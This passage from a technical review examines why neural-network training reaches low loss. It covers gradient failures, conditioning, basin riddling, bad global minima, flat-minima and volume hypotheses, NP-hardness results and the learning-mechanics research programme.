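The bound doesn't prove that SGD must fail. It applies to gradients averaged over all inputs, and *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity function from gradients on a list of random inputs. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) conjectures that SGD could learn random parities from a carefully designed starting point. The failure also concerns the population loss. By the theorem of Du and colleagues, a sufficiently wide network can fit any labels on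 a fixed training set, including parity labels, even if it hasn't learned the parity rule.

Extra labels can make such a task easy. In another experiment, each example consisted of k images of a line, and the network had to output the parity of the number of lines sloping one way. The network learned the task for k = 1 and 2 when trained only on this final answer, but failed for k = 3, even after 20,000 steps. For k = 3 or more, the useful part of the gradient at the start was so small compared with the noise that rounding errors could hide it. An earlier study had blamed a similar failure on local minima instead. When Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also supplied the slope of each line, 2,500 steps were enough.

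On a plateau, by contrast, the gradient is tiny. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues created a plateau by using a staircase activation, whose derivative is zero on every step. Replacing the steps with steep sigmoids made the gradient nonzero, but training was still slow and sometimes failed, particularly when the initial bias put the neuron on a wide flat stretch. They trained the neuron efficiently with an update rule that doesn't use the gradient.

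### Bad conditioning

Training can be extremely slow even on a convex loss. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network to find the position and size of each bend in a curve made of straight pieces, given the curve's heights at n = 100 points. A single linear layer can do this exactly, and its loss is convex. The largest curvature of the loss limits the step size, so gradient descent makes slow progress in the direction where the curvature is smallest. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, called the condition number, grows at least like n^3.5. Ignoring constants, that is about ten million for n = 100, and gradient descent needs a similar number of steps.

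A convolutional layer applies the same three weights, 1, −2 and 1, at every point, so the loss landscape has only three dimensions and the condition number falls to about n³. Rescaling the layer's inputs so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance lowers the condition number to about 1, and the number of training steps no longer depends on n. This rescaling is equivalent to using a suitable step size in each direction. A deeper network with more parameters still missed the fine detail at the bends.

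Physics-informed networks often have the same problem. Suppose we solve u″ + f = 0 on the interval from 0 to 1, with u = 0 at both ends, and write u as a sum of waves cₖ sin(kπx). If the loss is the squared error in the equation, its curvature with respect to cₖ is proportional to k⁴, so it is 10,000 times larger for the tenth wave than for the first. If the loss is the physical energy, the curvature is proportional to k², and the ratio is only 100. The parameters in this example are wave amplitudes rather than network weights, but several studies that Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard review found badly conditioned Hessians in physics-informed networks too, and recommend optimisers that take curvature into account.

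Another study they review traces failures to parts of the loss that converge at different rates. For example, the error in the equation can fall faster or more slowly than the penalties for violating the boundary conditions. The smooth landscapes that Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard plotted are consistent with this, because their losses had no such penalties.

### A target that the network can represent but not learn

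*The energy landscape of a simple neural network* describes a case where local minima do seem to be the obstacle. Gamst and Walker built a ReLU network by hand, with five hidden layers of five neurons, whose output is a rapid sawtooth added to a slowly varying curve. They trained networks of the same size to reproduce this output. Because the hand-built network has this same size, a perfect fit exists, but none of 320,000 runs found one. The typical result was a smooth curve without the sawtooth, with a mean squared error of about 0.0045.

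Every Hessian eigenvalue that Gamst and Walker computed after training with gradient descent was positive, though most were tiny. Some of these should be zero, because rescaling any of the 25 neurons leaves the output unchanged, but they computed the Hessian with a slightly smoothed ReLU. The minima are therefore not strict, but they found no sign of a direction in which the loss curves downwards. When they disturbed the weights of the perfect solution, gradient descent returned to it only if the disturbance was small enough.

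Gamst and Walker say that a larger network can learn the sawtooth. They also expect that a network of the original size could easily learn the output of another trained network, because such output tends to be smooth. The hand-built sawtooth is hard to learn because it uses the network's capacity in a way that training rarely does.

Training used gradient descent or a close variant in all these failures, and changing the architecture, target or starting point was often enough to make it work. The algorithm or the number of parameters alone therefore can't explain why training succeeds.

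## Do the solutions differ, and what decides which one training finds?

Two networks can fit the same training data perfectly and still give different answers on new inputs. The three examples that max(0, x) + max(0, −x) fits exactly, with inputs −1, 0 and 1 and targets 1, 0 and 1, have another exact fit:

max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, −x).

At x = 0.5, the first network outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 0. For any c between 0 and 1, max(0, (1 + c)x − c) + max(0, −x) also fits the examples, so a path of zero loss joins the two solutions, and the function changes all the way along that path. Trained networks can therefore behave differently even when a low-loss path joins them.

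### How much separately trained networks disagree

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and counted how often their predicted classes differed. The networks reached similar accuracy, but they disagreed much more often than snapshots from a single run did. Reordered neurons can't explain the disagreement, because reordering a network's neurons doesn't change its outputs.

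Accuracy puts a limit on the disagreement. Suppose that two networks each have accuracy a on a task with K classes. If they make their mistakes independently, they disagree on a share

2a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²(K − 2)/(K − 1)

of the inputs. The first term covers inputs that only one network gets right, and the second covers those that both get wrong in different ways. For an accuracy of 90% and ten classes, the share is 18.9%. The real networks disagreed less than this formula predicts, so they had some mistakes in common.

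Fort and colleagues also built a low-loss path between two of their networks. Accuracy stayed fairly constant along the path while the predictions changed, as in the example with two neurons. In another test, they varied the random initial weights and the random order of the training examples separately. Both made the predictions differ, but the initial weights had the larger effect.

The differences grow when the inputs don't resemble the training data. The team took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They measured how much the predicted probabilities differed using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical predictions. The divergence was 0.384 between independent runs and 0.153 between snapshots of one run.

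A standard test set comes from the same source as the training data, so two models can score equally on it even if they would behave differently elsewhere. Researchers call a task underspecified when the data and the usual tests don't distinguish between several such models. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a problem for the credibility of the whole field.

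### One flipped bit

Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, asked how small a change in the initial weights can alter the result of training. In their main example, a 12-layer convolutional network learned MNIST digits with 50% label noise. Training drove all the weights of some neurons in the last hidden layer to zero, and Ly and Gong classified each run by which neurons these were. A grid of 65,025 starting points in a single plane led to 1,772 different outcomes.

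They then trained pairs of networks whose initial weights differed by at most ε, and measured the share of pairs f(ε) that ended with different neurons missing. They fitted a power law,

f(ε) ∝ ε^φ.

If φ were 1, starting the networks ten times closer together would make different outcomes ten times rarer. The measured value was 0.000 ± 0.002 over ten orders of magnitude, so starting closer didn't make different outcomes any rarer. Even flipping the last bit of a stored weight, the smallest possible change to it, changed the outcome in 47.7% of cases. Random rounding errors didn't cause this, because the result was the same on ordinary processors, which repeat a calculation exactly.

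The networks' predictions differed much less than these figures suggest. Pairs with nearly identical starting points disagreed on about 2.9% of inputs, although this share also stopped shrinking as the starting points got closer. We can learn little about what a network computes from a list of its vanished neurons, because reordering the neurons changes the list but not the output.

Ly and Gong's proposed explanation is that the regions of starting weights leading to different outcomes are riddled, meaning that every start leading to one outcome has others arbitrarily close to it that lead elsewhere. Symmetry makes this possible. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical. With a large learning rate, the weights of such a pair can keep moving chaotically. Neurons that are similar but not identical are pulled together on average but pushed apart at some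 points of the chaotic motion, and the run can then reach a different outcome.

Ly and Gong confirmed that the conditions for riddling hold in a network with two tanh neurons and eight training examples. Most often, the two neurons became either identical or identical except with all signs reversed. Reversing all of a tanh neuron's signs doesn't change its contribution, so both outcomes allow exactly the same functions. The small model therefore shows that the final weights can be unpredictable, but it doesn't show this for the network's behaviour.

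For deep networks, the evidence is consistent with riddling but doesn't prove it. Ly and Gong found similar signs of it across about 500,000 networks, including residual networks and the language model BERT. The signs appeared with several optimisers and activation functions, and also without label noise. Smaller learning rates made the outcomes reproducible, but training then performed worse.

Altıntaş and colleagues also found in *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) that perturbing a run can send it to a different minimum. Among other things, they measured the loss barrier that remains after matching the two networks' neurons, a step that removes at least some of the differences due to neuron order.

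### Similar representations

Other evidence suggests that networks learn much the same things. Simon and colleagues list shared representations across models as one of the universal phenomena of deep learning. A network's representation of an input is the pattern of activity it produces in the hidden layers. Researchers usually compare two networks by checking whether inputs with similar representations in one also have similar representations in the other.

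Two networks can have similar representations and still disagree on some inputs. Both might place cats close to dogs and far from trucks, but draw the line between cats and dogs in slightly different places. They would then disagree only on a few borderline animals. The pairs in the one-bit experiment agreed on about 97% of inputs, which is consistent with largely shared representations.

Training is still sensitive to where it starts, even when networks learn similar representations. Ly and Gong repeated their analysis with 32 measures of similarity, including two standard ones for representations, and found that starting two networks closer together didn't make them more alike on those measures either.

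The remaining differences can be useful, because averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks cancels some of the mistakes they don't share. Fort and colleagues found that this works better than averaging the predictions of variants of one trained network, because the variants make nearly the same predictions.

### Perfect training accuracy, poor test accuracy

The separately trained networks so far differ in their individual predictions but have about the same accuracy. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, produced networks that fit the training data perfectly and predict new data badly. These minima are bad because of their test accuracy, not because of their training loss. The procedure has three steps:

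1. Make several copies of each training image, blank out a random part of each copy, and give every copy a random label.
2. Train a network from random weights until it fits these labels.
3. Continue from the resulting weights, now with the original images and correct labels.

The second step forces the network to memorise, because random labels contain no pattern to learn. The table compares the test accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 after the third step with that of the same network trained on the correct labels from a random start. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case.

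| Added to plain SGD | Random start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Altered copies of the images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

With plain SGD, the bad start cost almost 29 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, the loss reached 40 points in the worst case.

Plain SGD made only a small correction to the memorising network. Liu and colleagues divided the distance between the initial and final weights by the length of the final weight vector. This ratio was 0.95 when training started from random weights and 0.21 when it started from the memorising network.

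With all three additions, the ratio from the bad start rose to 12.4, which they interpret as SGD escaping from the region. But the ratio can only be that high if the initial weight vector was at least 11.4 times as long as the final one. Much of the distance therefore comes from weight decay shrinking the weights, so the test accuracy is better evidence of an escape.

Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, matters much more than researchers had thought, because it helps SGD find good solutions as well as choose between them. The table supports this only in part. Plain SGD reached 84.8% from a random start without any regularisation. Momentum alone repaired nearly all the damage from the bad start, although it adds no penalty for complicated solutions. At the usual setting of 0.9, momentum makes each gradient count about ten times as much in total,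 so larger effective steps may explain the improvement.

### Do noise and large steps favour flat minima?

Good and bad global minima have the same training accuracy, so training accuracy can't explain why plain SGD from a random start ends at the good ones. One possible explanation is that SGD tends to reach flat minima, which have low curvature.

Suppose the loss on new data has nearly the same shape as the training loss but is shifted by a small distance s. At a training minimum with curvature a in the direction of the shift, the loss on new data then exceeds the training loss by about ½as². For s = 0.1, the increase is 0.01 if a = 2, but 1 if a = 200. Flat minima should therefore generalise better.

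The algorithm also affects which solution training finds. Gradient descent can't settle where the sharpness is above 2/η, so a large learning rate η rules out the sharpest minima. The noise in SGD should have a similar effect because it is strongest in directions of high curvature, which, according to Huang and Deng, makes sharp minima easier to leave.

This account predicts that flatter solutions do better on new data than sharper ones with the same training loss, and that noisier training or larger steps lead to flatter solutions. Some evidence supports this. In the filter-normalised plots of Li, Xu and colleagues, flatter minima had lower test error. In *Flatland*, Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026) cite the success of sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method designed to find flat minima, as a sign that flatter minima may be better, at least on average.

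However, Dinh and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets*, objected that rescaling a ReLU network can change its sharpness without changing its function. If T multiplies a neuron's incoming weights and bias by α and divides its outgoing weights by α, then

F(Tθ) = F(θ)

for every θ. Differentiating both sides twice gives

H(Tθ) = T⁻¹H(θ)T⁻¹,

where H is the Hessian. If an outgoing weight had curvature h, its curvature is now α²h. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at least as large as any entry on its diagonal, so the sharpness is now at least α²h. As long as h is positive, we can make the sharpness as large as we like by increasing α. The test accuracy stays the same.

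High sharpness alone therefore can't make a network generalise badly. But the argument doesn't rule out every link between flatness and generalisation. Although rescaling can make any such minimum sharper, it can't make every minimum arbitrarily flat. In the landscape (1 − vw)², for example, no solution has a sharpness below 4. The sharpness of a network's flattest rescaled copy could still predict how well the network generalises. SGD also doesn't choose between rescaled copies at random, so sharpness could be informative about how well the networks it finds generalise.

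Huang and Deng suggest replacing sharpness with local entropy, which measures how much low-loss volume surrounds a solution. But local entropy can also differ between copies of the same solution. The band of low loss around the curve vw = 1 is about seven times as wide near (1, 1) as near (10, 0.1), so a neighbourhood of fixed size contains more low-loss volume around (1, 1).

### When the flattest point is a trap

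Galli and colleagues tested what happens when training reaches the flattest points possible. For a classifier with K classes, trained with mean squared error, the loss for one example is

(1/K) Σₖ (fₖ − yₖ)²,

where fₖ is the output for class k and yₖ the target. Each output has its own bias in the last layer, and the second derivative with respect to that bias is always 2/K. The sharpness can therefore never be below 2/K, which is 0.2 for ten classes.

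The researchers trained image classifiers by gradient descent on 5,000 images, with the largest steps that still allowed convergence. Their method doubles the learning rate while the new loss stays below a reference value based on earlier losses, and halves it if the loss is too high. Because the reference value can exceed the current loss, the loss may rise from one step to the next.

Some runs reached a sharpness of exactly 2/K within about 100 steps and then stopped improving, with accuracy no better than guessing. With ten classes, their loss was about 0.09, the same as for a network that outputs 0.1 for every class. The gradients in the hidden layers had almost vanished, and only the biases of the last layer were still learning. The Hessian also had negative eigenvalues, so these points were close to saddles, not minima. In at least one layer, more than 95% of the neurons' outputs were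 close to zero, but this share was very high in successful runs too, so inactive neurons alone don't explain the failure.

At the edge of stability, the sharpness stays near 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so a learning rate of K would lower it to its minimum of 2/K. Galli and colleagues therefore kept the learning rate below K. Under this limit, runs that had previously failed reached low training loss and better test accuracy, with a sharpness slightly above the minimum.

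The result contradicts the idea that training should always move towards flatter regions. But the flattest points here had a much higher training loss than the successful solutions, so flatter minima could still generalise better when the training loss is equal. Galli and colleagues make the same distinction, and add that the differences in test accuracy need confirming in larger experiments.

### Would random search find good solutions too?

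The volume hypothesis gives SGD a much smaller role. It holds that solutions that generalise well take up most of the low-loss part of parameter space, so almost any search would end at one. If so, a random search that fits the training data should generalise as well as SGD.

A single neuron shows how this could work. Suppose it labels an input x as positive if w·x > 0, and its weights w are random draws from a Gaussian distribution. Two inputs at an angle of 10° then get different labels with probability 10/180, or 1 in 18. So among the neurons that label one training example correctly, 17 in 18 give the same label to a test input 10° away, without any training. If each model instead stored a separate random label for every input, only half of the models that fit the training example would give the test input the same label.

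Researchers can test the hypothesis on real networks by drawing random weights until a network fits all the training data, a method called guess and check. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, a 2024 comparison of this method with SGD, uses a random function as its baseline. When there are two possible labels, a random function fits n examples with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is 1 in 1,024 for ten examples and about one in a billion for thirty. A network with random weights can have a higher or lower chance than this, but guess and check is still practical only for very small training sets.

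Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, used this method and found that random networks generalise well if they fit the training data. *Neural Redshift* (2024) repeats the test and reports that the result holds with squared error instead of cross-entropy loss, but not when the network is replaced with a model built to have no preference for simple functions. The result therefore depends on the architecture, which makes most random weight settings compute simple functions. Low-loss solutions that generalise badly still exist, but random sampling is unlikely to find them.

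Other experiments gave conflicting results on the volume hypothesis. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) notes that one set of guess-and-check experiments found poor generalisation, while estimates based on simulated molecular motion supported the hypothesis. The two groups of experiments used training sets of different sizes.

Pakman and colleagues therefore studied sizes in between. They used binary networks, whose weights take only two values, and estimated how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy. Their algorithm, Replica Exchange Wang–Landau, steers a random walk away from combinations it has already visited often, so it also reaches rare ones, such as those with perfect training accuracy. This lets them study larger training sets than guess and check can handle.

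Across several architectures and datasets, networks trained with gradients generalised better than randomly sampled ones, but the advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. SGD's bias toward certain solutions may therefore matter most when data are scarce. With more data, the volume hypothesis describes the results better, at least for these binary networks. Whether the trend holds for networks with continuous weights trained on millions of examples is unknown.

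### Where the two accounts conflict

Flatter minima have a larger volume of low-loss points around them. Around a minimum with positive curvature in every direction, the volume where the loss stays within a small fixed amount of the minimum is proportional to 1/√(det H), where H is the Hessian. If one minimum has half the curvature of another in each of 100 directions, this volume is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as large. A search that picks low-loss points at random would therefore end near the flatter minimum almost every time, even without noise or large steps.

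Rescaling is also a problem for the volume account. In the landscape (1 − vw)², the region where the loss is below 0.01 is a thin band around the curve vw = 1, with infinite total area. To say which solutions take up most of the volume, we have to choose a probability distribution over the weights, and the answer can depend on that choice. In guess and check, it is the distribution used to draw the random weights.

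The accounts disagree about how much the optimiser matters. If noise and step size decide which solution training finds, changing them should change the test accuracy even when the training loss is the same, whereas if volume decides, changing the optimiser should have little effect. The advantage of gradient training on small datasets contradicts the strict version of the volume account, but it doesn't show that flatness causes the advantage.

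The random-label experiment is a problem for both accounts. Plain SGD used the same batch size and learning rates from either start, yet its noise and steps didn't move it away from the bad solutions. Liu and colleagues found that the networks from the bad start had larger weights and were more likely to misclassify images after small changes, but they didn't compare the sharpness of the solutions. The volume account fails here because a run that barely moves from its start doesn't sample the low-loss region evenly, even though good solutions may fill most of it.

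A random start could still favour good solutions if they occupy most of the nearby volume, but they aren't simply closer. For the 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the relative distance from the random start was 0.95 for the good solution and 0.88 for the bad one. Plain SGD reached the bad solution only after first training on random labels.

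## Why is there no general explanation yet?

A general explanation would identify which networks, datasets and training methods lead to low loss, and why. It can't cover every dataset, because training is computationally hard in the worst case, even for tiny networks.

### A network of three neurons

In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest studied a network with n binary inputs, two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Each neuron compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold and outputs one of two values. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights and thresholds fit a given training set. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and a quick algorithm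 for any one of them would give a quick algorithm for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NP), but this is unproved.

The proof turns another NP-complete problem, set splitting, into a training set. The task in set splitting is to divide items into two groups so that no given set lies entirely within one group. For example, suppose there are three items and the sets {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The items become the negative examples (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The sets become the positive examples (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), with a 1 for each member. The origin is also a positive example.

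Suppose the network's output is positive only when both hidden neurons are above their thresholds. Every negative example must then fall below at least one neuron's threshold, and that neuron determines the item's group. If items 1 and 2 both fall below the same threshold, so does their sum (1, 1, 0), because the origin is above it, and the network gets a positive example wrong. Weights that fit all the examples therefore give a valid split. Conversely, the split {1, 3} and {2} gives a perfect fit, with weights (−1, 3, −1) and (3, −1, 3) and thresholds of −½. Six more examples, with three extra inputs, force the output neuron to combine the hidden neurons in this way.

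According to *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021), Jones later proved a similar result for two sigmoid neurons, and Goel and colleagues proved one for a single ReLU neuron. Froese and Hertrich proved in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023) that training a ReLU network with one hidden layer is NP-hard even when each input is just two numbers.

### Worst cases and typical problems

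If P ≠ NP, every fast training algorithm, including gradient descent, fails on some training sets for these networks. The theorems don't show how common such training sets are, or whether datasets of photographs or text ever resemble them.

Hardness also depends on how well the network can fit the data. Finding the best weights for a single ReLU neuron is hard only if no weights fit every example exactly. If an exact fit exists, it satisfies w·x = y for every positive target and w·x ≤ 0 for every zero target. These conditions are linear, so linear programming quickly finds weights that meet them.

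Changing the network can also make the same data easy to fit. Blum and Rivest considered a network whose output neuron is positive when exactly one hidden neuron is positive. Training this network is NP-complete if inputs can take three values. But a single neuron that also receives the products of all pairs of inputs can classify the same data, and linear programming can train it. With 100 inputs, this adds about 5,000 products. Very wide networks also avoid the difficulty. If a network has one sigmoid neuron per example and random incoming weights, solving linear equations for the outgoing weights is typically enough to fit the data.

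Large language models are not that wide, and often have fewer parameters than training tokens. A proof that they quickly get close to their lowest possible loss would probably have to use some property of the training text.

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that refutes a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Satisfiability is the problem of setting n on–off switches so that every rule in a list holds, where each rule involves at most three switches. ETH was the conjecture that the time needed to solve this problem grows exponentially with n. The refutation does not establish that P = NP, so the NP-hardness results still stand (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). It also has no practical effect on training, because the new algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables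 or clauses, which is more than any computer can store (Szeider, 2026, *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*).

### What makes real data easy?

Nobody can yet state mathematically which properties of real data make training work. Simon and colleagues list some regularities, such as Zipf's law, which says that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. These regularities are far from enough for a theorem. For example, shuffling all the words in a book doesn't change their frequencies, so Zipf's law still holds, but there is no grammar left to learn.

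Theorists usually assume that training examples are independent draws from one distribution. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of language model theory, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) note that web text breaks this assumption because it mixes sources that differ in kind and quality. The targets matter too, since parity labels can make even simple binary inputs practically impossible to learn from.

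For large image classifiers, structure in the labels matters more for predicting new data than for reaching low training loss. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a blog post, describes a 2016 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave the ImageNet photographs random labels. A standard network still reached 95.2% accuracy on the training set. An explanation of low training loss in such networks must therefore hold even for random labels, so it can't by itself explain their accuracy on new images, which depends on the labels making sense.

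### Too many minima to list, and too hard to check

Even a small ReLU network with one hidden layer has too many activation regions for us to search them one by one and compare the minima, as we might try to do in the absence of a theory of the data. With one input, a bias and 1,000 examples, each neuron has 2,000 possible activation patterns, so 100 neurons give 2,000¹⁰⁰ regions, or about 10³³⁰. If we count networks that differ only in the order of their neurons as one, more than 10¹⁷² regions remain.

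Even checking whether a single point is a local minimum can be infeasible. The usual check uses the Hessian, which has 10¹⁸ entries for a billion parameters and would need four million terabytes at four bytes each. Software can estimate its extreme eigenvalues without storing it, but rounding errors can make a tiny negative eigenvalue indistinguishable from zero. Continuous symmetries, such as rescaling, also make some eigenvalues exactly zero at a local minimum.

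When eigenvalues are zero, higher-order terms may decide. Consider

F(x) = Σᵢⱼ Qᵢⱼ xᵢ²xⱼ²,

whose gradient and Hessian are both zero at the origin. The origin is a local minimum only if F is never negative. One point with a negative value is enough to rule this out, but there is no known way to give a short proof in every case that no such point exists. Tian and So (2023), in *Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks*, cite a 1987 proof by Murty and Kabadi that checking local minima of fourth-degree polynomials is co-NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, no quick algorithm can do this for all of them.

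ReLU adds kinks, where even the slope is hard to interpret. Take

f(x, y) = max(0, x) − max(0, y).

Standard software sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, so it reports a zero gradient at the origin, even though f decreases as y increases from zero. Tian and So proved that it is co-NP-hard to check, even approximately, whether a piecewise linear function has a downhill direction at a given point. They extended the result to the loss of a shallow convolutional network.

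*Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses* (Ye, 2026) studies how the time needed to check for a minimum depends on the number of parameters d. If a piecewise linear function takes s bits to describe, a direct search can do the check in time that grows like s to a power proportional to d. Ye proved that no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case, assuming that finding k mutually connected points in a network of N points takes time that grows like N to a power proportional to k. This assumption follows from ETH, but it could still be true even though ETH has been refuted.

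Checking whether a point is a local minimum is easier in special cases. *Efficiently testing local optimality and escaping saddles for ReLU networks* (2018) gives a test for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, which Tian and So say takes polynomial time. But the test works only at the exact point. For the function |x|, it would accept the minimum at x = 0 but reject x = 0.0001, and training almost never lands exactly on a kink. Tian and So's own test tolerates small distances under certain conditions, but it checks for a generalised kind of critical point rather than a minimum. Safran and Shamir certified minima by computer in networks with about 400 weights or fewer. This isn't feasible for a model with billions of weights, so we can't directly test explanations that assume such a model ends at a minimum.

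### Assumptions and practice

The existing theorems avoid these obstacles by assuming simple networks, simple data or enormous width:

| Assumption | Examples of theorems | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| No activation functions | Kawaguchi; Laurent and von Brecht | Non-linear activations and attention |
| One hidden layer | Du and colleagues; Safran and Shamir | Many layers |
| A layer with at least as many neurons as training examples | Nguyen; Wang | Widths far smaller than the dataset |
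| Gaussian or nearly perpendicular inputs | Safran and Shamir; Dana and colleagues | Text from many sources |
| Training that converges | Petit and colleagues | Training usually stops while the loss could still fall |

Removing one assumption often means strengthening another. Wang's theorem covers deep transformers, but for a trillion tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, it requires a layer with more than 10¹⁷ neurons.

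The theorems' conclusions could still be true for language models that don't meet their conditions, because those conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Training clearly works without them, but the theorems don't explain why, since they only cover cases where the conditions are met.

### Is "no bad minima" the right goal?

Researchers disagree about how to close this gap. For years, many hoped to prove that wide networks have no bad local minima. Ding, Li and Sun gave a reason to abandon that goal in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*. They showed that bad minima can exist at any width, and concluded that the absence of such minima "may be unable to explain the benefit of over-parameterization". They stressed that this does not mean wide networks are hard to train.

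A similar reversal happened in matrix recovery, the task of reconstructing a matrix from a limited number of measurements. Theorists had explained the success of gradient descent there by proving that, under a certain assumption, no bad minima exist. Later work found that the assumption was too strong for practical problems, most of which do have bad minima. Gradient descent works on these problems anyway, and the reason is unclear.

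### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues propose a theory of training that they call learning mechanics, by analogy with physics. It would predict aggregate quantities, such as the loss or the sharpness, instead of the value of every weight. The goal would be to predict typical behaviour accurately rather than to give worst-case guarantees, so NP-hardness would not rule it out.

Their best practical example concerns the learning rate. The best value for a small model is usually wrong for a wider one, so engineers would have to search again at great cost. A method called maximal update parameterisation, or μP, writes the learning rate as

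η = η₀ · widthᶜ.

The theory of very wide networks gives the exponent c that each type of layer needs for the network to keep learning features as its width grows. Engineers can then find η₀ on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't fully explain why this works so well, because real networks' widths are far smaller than the size of their datasets.

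The programme does not yet explain why training reaches low loss. Simon and colleagues accept that over-parameterisation makes optimisation easier but want to know how. They expect the answer to depend on specific properties of networks and natural data. They also lack a general model to calculate with. Deep linear networks have realistic, non-linear training dynamics but can compute only linear functions, whereas kernel models can compute non-linear functions but have linear training dynamics. Only a few special cases combine both kinds of non-linearity.

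### Doubts about the programme

*Quick paper review*, a response on the forum LessWrong, argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained facts researchers already knew. The reviewer accepts μP as an exception, but adds that engineers could have found its rules by experiment or from toy models. The reviewer also objects that learning mechanics is not a theory of all deep learning, since it doesn't try to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned.

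The two sides disagree about how useful the theory has been for language models. The reviewer reports engineers saying that academic theories of this kind have not helped in practice. In an interview with Imbue, a company that funds his research, Simon said that practitioners used μP's transfer method a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Neither gives data on how much the theory helped. In a later post, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, the reviewer credited at least one line of theory with cumulative progress and confirmed predictions, and recommended that newcomers study mean-field theory and the work behind μP.

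A commenter on the review argued that theory struggles with the largest models because we lack a theory of data. The reviewer replied that data can't be the whole answer, because a rock learns nothing from any amount of it. Simon and colleagues also want both a theory of data and a theory of how networks learn from it.

### The case for studying the landscape

A theory of training still needs to describe the loss surface. Simon and colleagues' open problems include why sharpness tends to rise during training and how curvature affects the features a network learns. Landscape theorems also apply more broadly than theories of one algorithm, because a proof that no bad valleys exist holds for any optimiser. Such a proof doesn't guarantee that the optimiser succeeds, however.

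Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how much of parameter space has a loss close to the minimum, instead of counting minima. For the loss x², the points with loss below ε form an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). For x⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4), which is 100 times as long when ε = 10⁻⁸. The exponent therefore measures how flat the minimum is, even when the Hessian is zero.

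*The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'* (Hoogland, 2023) called singular learning theory the most likely route to a theory of deep learning, because it connects the structure of individual models to the behaviour of the whole class. One commenter objected that it could not yet predict non-trivial properties of real networks, and that the neural tangent kernel was better at this. The theory also may not describe training accurately, because it assumes parameters are drawn at random from a probability distribution that favours low loss, and gradient descent may not sample them that way.
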